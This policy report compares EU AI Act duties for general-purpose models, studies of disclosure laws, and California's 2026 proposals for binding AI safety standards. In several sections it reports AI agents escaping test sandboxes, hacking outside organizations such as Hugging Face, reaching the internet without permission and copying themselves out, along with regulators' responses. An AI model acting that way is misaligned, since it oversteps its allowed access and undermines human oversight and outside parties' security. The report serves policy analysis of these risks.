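Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, describes two ways a model can fall into this class. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model based on factors such as its number of users and its access to tools. Both routes apply regardless of the developer's revenue or location, as long as it offers the model in the EU. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer over the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses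 no systemic risk.

The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urge the Commission to update the threshold or add tests based on capability.

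### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

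The duty to mitigate is the main difference from SB 53, which requires a developer to carry out whatever its own framework promises. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed answer. Independent experts drafted the code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

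Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

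Following the Code is a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues write that it is not conclusive evidence. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies, only to companies that meet official European technical standards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstates the benefit of signing when it extends this presumption to signatories that follow the Code.

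### How a signatory decides whether to release a model

A signatory first writes a framework, which it must complete at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

It then identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code gives examples such as major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, and the concentration of power.

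This arrangement was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to other risks, such as violations of fundamental rights. Extreme dangers took up most of the mandatory list, and the other risks became ones a company must consider. Even so, the Code covers several hypothetical events that fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

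| Event | Would a signatory have to assess the risk? |
|---|---|
| A criminal directs a model through a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property. | Yes. Cyber offense includes making human attackers more effective. |
| A model helps a campaign deceive millions of voters. | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| A flaw in one model disrupts hundreds of hospitals on the same morning, and 60 patients die. | Probably. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical sectors. |
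| Over a year, 200 people in different places kill themselves after conversations with a chatbot. | Unclear. The company must consider public mental health, but weaker models may pose the same danger, and a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable ones. |

For each risk, the signatory works out scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It may give the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

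The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to make this decision and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

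The signatory must add a safety margin when it applies these criteria, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, or someone may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where a model can guide novices through 50 percent of the steps in a laboratory procedure. In the company's tests, the model guides them through 44 percent. But when outside experts tested earlier models, they got results 8 points higher than the company's staff did. Adding those 8 points gives 52 percent, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

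A margin like this partly offsets the incentive to test less thoroughly, because weaker tests should mean more uncertainty and therefore a wider margin. How well this works depends on the AI Office, because the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and a company could choose a small one.

The published version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework seems to fall short of the Code in two places. First, it gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks. The Code lets signatories use other criteria only for additional risks they identify. Second, the framework does not assign specific safeguards to individual tiers, although the Code requires at least a general description. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office might fill both gaps, but the public cannot check.

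Finally, the signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps to make them acceptable, such as withholding the model, restricting who can use it or recalling it, and then repeat the assessment. This resembles the ban on unreasonable risk in SB 1047, except that the signatory initially judges the risk by its own criteria.

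### Outside testers and the report to the AI Office

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have enough time and access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators run their own tests.

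A company can skip outside testing only if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified testers, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

By the time it releases the model, the signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all test results relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for a signatory to show only the reassuring cases. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable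 models, it must generally update the report every six months.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It may let a company acting in good faith submit the full version up to 15 business days after release, if the company immediately sends an interim report with its justification. A dangerous model could therefore be on the market before any official has read the test results.

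Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
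| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's initial report would have been due on 25 July, five days after it linked its models to the attack. In its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, OpenAI would have had to analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describe any related pattern of near misses it had detected. California's law does not require any of that analysis.

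### How little the public sees

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Act also requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential.

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with its framework because both were public. A European watchdog relying only on documents published under the Code might have much less to compare. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to produce independent public evidence in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four mandatory risks and tested 18 models. Scoring each model by its worst results instead of its average lowered the scores by 14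 to 37 points. A company that published only averages could therefore make a model look considerably safer than its worst results suggest. But public benchmarks cannot show what happens inside a company, such as whether anyone is monitoring its agents.

Confidentiality also lets a company give a regulator details of tests of its model's biological weapons capabilities that it could never safely publish. But the public must trust the regulator to have the staff and expertise to understand what it receives. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's drafters had called for a safety unit of 100 within a team of 200. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical experts far more than usual and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

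### Is this a safety standard?

The duty to mitigate is a general but substantive safety standard, because European lawmakers, not developers, decided that systemic risks must be reduced. Developers work out most of the details, but they must justify them to a regulator that can reject them.

SB 53 would let a company accept a 10 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack, but the AI Office could object that the company had not mitigated the risk and demand that it do more. The Office would find it harder to object to a risk of 1 in 10,000, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a number to compare it with. It would be harder still to challenge a company that described its risk only as "moderate".

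The Code is much stricter about testing. The hypothetical company that relied on a 50-question biology quiz would pass its audit in Illinois, but the Code would require it to use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones, and to try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. Outside evaluators would also test the model. Even if the company could still use the quiz, the model's score of 48 against a threshold of 50 would leave a thin safety margin.

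The Code also requires signatories to plan security that can withstand at least an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories must encrypt model weights, keep a register of every copy and sandbox models to prevent them from copying themselves out, or use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praises the Code for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes it for giving companies too little guidance on turning those requirements into working risk management. Both are partly right, because the Code sets concrete standards for testing and security but gives companies too little guidance on deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision that matters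 most.

The result is close to what Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2024, which was to start with binding principles and add detailed rules later. Anderljung later became one of the Code's vice-chairs. If the AI Office consistently rejects weak criteria, its decisions could gradually form a standard for all companies. If it accepts whatever companies propose, they will be able to meet the duty to mitigate with little more than a persuasive report.

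### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and treats these powers as a fallback.

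The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which give officials far more access than any American state has. They can demand a model's weights and source code, and access to the computers that run it, including access beyond what the company's own employees have. They can make the company turn off logging so that it can't watch how they test. In an emergency, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

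Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue:

- 3 percent of $50 billion = $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.
- A model expected to bring in 1 percent of revenue earns $500 million a year, so $1.5 billion is three years of its sales.

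A large European fine would cost a company more than delaying a risky model, whereas California's maximum fine can be less than the cost of a day's delay. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the European maximum is €15 million, because 3 percent of their turnover would be less than that. A company with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined 15 percent of it.

These are maximum amounts, and any fine must be proportionate. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

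### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected, unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

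Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office's formal requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

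As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

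### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The companies may have a good defense because the agents escaped during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, cites a second provision that excludes the same activities from the Act's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the escapes.

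Bloomberg's sources replied that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports them, because it requires developers to mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development". If the exemption covered everything before release, that word would have little effect. The lawyers can answer that it refers to risks that begin in development and appear after release, such as a hidden flaw from training.

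The exemption looks strongest for the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It looks weaker for the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that preview was available in Europe, the company was no longer testing a model "before" it reached the market.

The Act may treat routine internal use differently from testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. On that reading, the Act could cover an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

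The European Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, but it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A ruling could take years. California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use, but the state receives only summaries of the risks and cannot order a developer to reduce them.

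## What disclosure laws achieved in other industries

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to tell whether they make a catastrophe less likely. In other industries, governments have for decades required companies to publish facts about their risks, and researchers have measured some of the results. Disclosure has often changed how companies behave, but the evidence that it reduced harm is weaker than is commonly believed.

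### From a published fact to a safer product

A disclosure law works indirectly, through a chain of events that Fung, Weil and colleagues call the action cycle in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004). The law makes a company publish new information. People notice it, understand it and change what they buy or where they invest. The company notices the change, works out the reason and improves its product. A binding standard skips most of these steps because it specifies what the company must do.

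The chain can break at any point. Suppose shoppers use new nutrition labels to choose cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say that the labels affected what shoppers bought but were not effective, because they were meant to prevent heart disease. Labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces achieved little, partly because workers could not easily change jobs.

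Hospital errors are a more serious example. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Fung and colleagues found that state laws requiring hospitals to disclose errors had not made patients safer. Distinguishing an error from bad luck can take an expert investigation, few people are present when most errors happen, and patients often have little choice of hospital. Incident reporting for AI has some of the same problems, as the dispute over the Hugging Face breach showed.

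Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure law before any information is published. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before the government first published their figures. An AI developer might likewise drop a risky plan because it would be embarrassed to describe it in a system card, and outsiders would never know.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of disclosure laws. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) blames the politics behind these laws, companies' incentives and, most of all, readers' inability to use the information. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and ignore many cases in which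 disclosure seems to work. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) is more sympathetic to disclosure, but its study of 18 policies also found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers.

Much of this criticism concerns fine print that ordinary consumers ignore, so it applies less to system cards, whose most important readers are specialists at groups such as METR and the Midas Project. The criticism of lawmakers applies more directly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that policymakers sometimes have to "bite the bullet" and decide which problems need a meaningful regulatory response. A disclosure law lets a legislature put off that decision.

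### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the most persuasive success story for disclosure laws was Los Angeles County's system of restaurant hygiene grades. The county had long inspected restaurants, but diners did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their letter grades in the window. The first cards appeared in 1998.

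Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants, along with hospital admissions across California. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the cards, but afterward restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

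The last finding, the drop in illness, became famous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and that people cited the drop in 61 percent of the debates the researchers identified. The three researchers believed the finding themselves until they planned a trial of grades in the Seattle area and realized that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that they would struggle to detect even a 20 percent improvement.

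Ho and colleagues reexamined the effect of the Los Angeles grades using 26 years of hospital data instead of five. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak, caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the county introduced the grades. From 1997 to 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found about the same benefit. With a more complete statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

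Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but agreed that the decline was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no significant evidence. It would also be odd for the grades to help Orange County more than Los Angeles.

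The reanalysis did not examine the findings on scores and revenue, but it weakens the one on scores. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out that scores rose because inspectors had become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent to 83 percent by 2003. Without the drop in illness as evidence, it is hard to know how much of that rise came from cleaner kitchens. AI developers that reported steadily better results on their own safety tests would raise the same doubt, and more strongly, because no government inspector scores them.

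### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of pollution in the United States. Plants that handle large quantities of certain chemicals must report every year how much they release, but the law does not limit the amount.

Requiring companies to disclose their toxic releases appeared to be very successful. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, cites Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures showing that reported releases fell by 44 percent after disclosure began and by 58 percent between 1988 and 2005. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies' share prices dropped when they disclosed releases. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices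 dropped most went on to report the largest cuts in releases.

But the companies measured their own pollution. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that many of the cuts were "paper changes", and that some plants passed their waste on to other firms. One early study found that actual releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported amount. The database also counts pounds regardless of toxicity, so a plant could improve its figures by switching to a more poisonous chemical that was not on the list.

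Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported did not always show up in the readings. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural sets of numbers, far more figures begin with 1 than with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those releases accurately. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later found that the lead figures had become more reliable.

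*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the inventory has not led companies to pollute less. That may be too strong, because "not always" allows for some real reductions, but the 44 percent figure clearly overstates what disclosure achieved. Binding rules probably account for part of the 44 percent, since *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2010) calculates that the Clean Air Act regulated 39 percent of the releases by weight.

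The article also argues that environmental disclosure works best when it leads to legal action. Consumers often ignore the cancer warnings that California's Proposition 65 requires, but the state's list of dangerous chemicals led directly to new state and federal rules. This example is more encouraging for lawmakers who see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation than for anyone who expects publicity alone to make developers careful.

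### Planning rules for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 states went beyond disclosure and required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) analyzed just over 31,000 plants. Plants subject to these rules cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

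Bennear's result is the best evidence in this section for laws like SB 53, which also make companies write plans. A national trend toward cleaner production would not explain it, because the trend would have affected plants in the other states too. But her data came from the same self-reported inventory, so her result could be wrong if the planning rules changed how plants estimated their pollution.

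Bui studied a wider range of state programs, including some that only offered advice or awards. In data on 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003, average releases fell by about 12 percent after a state adopted a program. Free technical help and training worked best. Penalties for failing to report mostly made no difference, except for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor themselves.

Technical help may have worked because preventing pollution can save money. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so the factory may carry out a plan voluntarily once it has written one. An AI developer doesn't save money this way by blocking dangerous biology questions, so it may need the threat of a penalty to carry out its plan.

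In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash review four studies of planning rules and similar efforts. They recommend that governments consider such approaches, but conclude that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make these approaches the main tool of environmental protection.

American meat and poultry regulation combines a planning rule with a binding standard. As Coglianese and Lazer describe, plants must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, and keep records. Each plant writes its own plan, and no official has to approve it in advance. But federal inspectors can read the records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation even if it followed its plan. SB 53 requires a plan but has no equivalent of the rule against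 shipping contaminated meat.

After Bhopal, American regulators also wrote planning rules to prevent chemical accidents, which resemble AI catastrophes more than routine pollution does. Coglianese and Nash explain that such accidents often result from complicated interactions inside a company, which makes them hard to prevent by requiring a particular technology or a measurable result. This is a good argument for planning rules in AI, but the studies by Bennear and Bui measured routine pollution, so they do not show that planning prevents rare disasters.

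### Incident reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The government then created a confidential reporting system for near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Airlines must also report some serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers must report most incidents only after someone is injured.

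Aviation reporting has always supplemented safety standards. The FAA also certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and sets rules for how airlines operate, so it is hard to say how much of aviation's good safety record comes from the reports. The reports are useful mainly because someone can act on them, for example by changing a chart, a procedure or a rule that every airline must follow.

### When disclosure has worked

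| Case | Did binding standards also apply? | How common and measurable was the harm? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes. The county already inspected restaurants and helped maintain minimum hygiene. | Common. Laboratories confirmed about 1,700 salmonella cases a year in Los Angeles, but outbreaks obscured the trend. | Scores rose, and customers favored restaurants with an A. The effect on illness is doubtful. |
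| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly. Disclosure was the main federal rule for many releases. | Constant and measurable in pounds, but companies reported their own figures. | Reported releases fell sharply, partly on paper. |
| State planning rules | Partly, as for the inventory | The same | Plants reported larger cuts than those in other states. |
| Aviation reports | Yes, for aircraft, pilots and airlines | Crashes are rare, but near misses are common. | The reports reveal hazards. Their separate effect on crashes is unclear. |

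Disclosure changed behavior most when people could quickly understand the information and compare companies. A restaurant's hygiene grade is a single letter, while the system cards that AI developers publish are long and have no common format.

Readers of a disclosure also need a way to put pressure on the company. Diners can eat elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares. AI customers can switch models, but a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon may still be excellent at writing software, so the danger gives them little reason to switch. The specialists who read system cards closely understand the danger better, but most have no power over the developer.

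Someone other than the company should check what it discloses. County inspectors graded restaurants, but chemical plants reported on themselves, and regulators mostly could not verify their figures. AI developers under SB 53 are in much the same position as the chemical plants. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to check some of what developers report.

Disclosure laws also work better when businesses can improve quickly and at low cost. A restaurant can clean its kitchen in a day, whereas an AI developer might have to delay a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even after a business makes changes, people need a way to find out whether they reduced the harm.

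### Why rare catastrophes are a hard case

Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and economists were still arguing in 2019 about whether restaurant hygiene grades had reduced them. Researchers would have far fewer AI catastrophes to count. As an invented example, suppose a disclosure law would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

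| Period | Chance of no catastrophe if the law does nothing | Chance of no catastrophe if the law halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.99^10 = 90 percent | 0.995^10 = 95 percent |
| 100 years | 0.99^100 = 37 percent | 0.995^100 = 61 percent |

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked, and even a century without one would be weak evidence. A catastrophe in the first year would not prove that the law had failed, either.

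Customers and investors have the same problem. In most years a reckless developer and a careful one would both have a clean record, and the reckless one might have released its models sooner. A restaurant that makes people ill can lose customers, clean up and win them back. A developer whose model helps cause a pandemic may also improve its practices afterward, but that would not undo the deaths.

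The usual answer is to track warning signs, as aviation does. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges enough model escapes during tests to show whether they are becoming rarer, but the count could be a misleading measure of risk. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, and a more capable model might escape less often but do more damage when it does. Bui found a similar problem in pollution data. Reported releases rose in states that charged filing fees, possibly because reporting had changed rather than because plants were polluting more.

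Warning signs are also less informative for some dangers than for others. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers usually leaves records, but someone who gets useful advice about a virus from a model and then gives up may leave nothing that looks like an incident. For biological weapons, the public would therefore have to rely mostly on tests of what a model can do, and the developer usually designs those tests.

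### Limits of the comparisons

Some differences favor the AI laws. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so officials and watchdogs can read every framework closely, which nobody could do with reports from 31,000 factories. SB 53 also requires more than the Toxics Release Inventory does, because developers must follow their own frameworks.

The small number of companies also makes the laws harder to evaluate. Bennear could compare plants in 14 states with plants elsewhere, but the leading American developers all fall under much the same state laws, so there is no obvious group to compare them with.

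AI also changes much faster than restaurant kitchens or chemical plants, so published test results go out of date sooner, and so would standards based on them. The studies of restaurant grades and pollution compare disclosure or planning with existing rules, not with a stricter standard, so they cannot show that a binding standard would work better for AI.

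## California's 2026 proposals to set binding safety standards

SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. In November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom endorsed recommendations that the state should decide instead. Two bills introduced on 7 December, neither of which is law, would give the state part of that role. Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let officials issue emergency orders. Senate Bill 27 (SB 27) would limit how much computing power those companies may use to make AI more capable.

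### From OpenAI's request to the November report

OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed two laws on independent audits by mid-September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

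In an executive order, also in September, Newsom told state agencies to carry out both laws faster. He also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, and asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Lawmakers were pursuing the same questions. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes an October hearing at which they questioned AI executives and outside experts.

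The state's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the announcement that accompanied it, the report recommends that:

- the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow;
- companies undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy models;
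- companies report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The first recommendation is the biggest change. In 2025 the California Assembly's privacy committee described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to keep the public safe. Newsom now accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. The same criticism applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, because developers write their own safety rules under that law too.

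Standards for "all AI companies" would partly answer Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. They would also be hard to write, because a single standard covering both OpenAI and a ten-person company selling a scheduling tool would require either very little of OpenAI or far too much of the small company. The announcement does not specify any test a model must pass or any level of risk that would be too high.

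### AB 1: more companies, more incidents

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1, the ASSURE Act. In August, she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Her summary of AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), presents the bill as a stronger version of SB 53. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, are co-sponsors.

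AB 1 would lower the computation threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The European Union already uses the 10^25 threshold. Ten thousand A100 chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations and a little over five weeks to perform 10^25.

AB 1 would still place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", but it would define them as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by their revenue. A startup that has spent $2 billion on training and earned almost nothing has only the lighter duties under SB 53 but would have the full set under AB 1. A company that earns $600 million a year, mostly from other products, and spends $50 million on frontier AI would go from the full set to the lighter duties.

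AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk. This would be the first addition to the closed list of dangers that California, New York and Illinois now share, so the three states' definitions would no longer match. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. Under SB 53, a developer can use a new model internally for months before assessing it if the developer's own framework allows that.

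The bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kinds of loss of control that became known in summer 2026. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour instead of 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

The wider definition would probably matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after linking it to its own models, so a 24-hour deadline would have gained the state little. But OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a report by the San Francisco news site Focal News. Under the wider definition, the state might have received reports of many of those incidents as they happened.

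A developer will often know very little after 24 hours, so the first report may have to be a short notice that something has gone wrong, with the explanation to follow. Arnold and Llerena recommended roughly this approach for urgent incidents, but it works only if the developer has a duty to send the explanation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Under AB 1, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, much as the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission places full-time inspectors at power plants. In Illinois, by contrast, each developer will choose its own auditor.

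An evaluator working at the company could also notice what a yearly audit would miss. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were partly off for about eleven months. In May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. In both cases, someone whose only job was to look for danger might have raised the alarm sooner.

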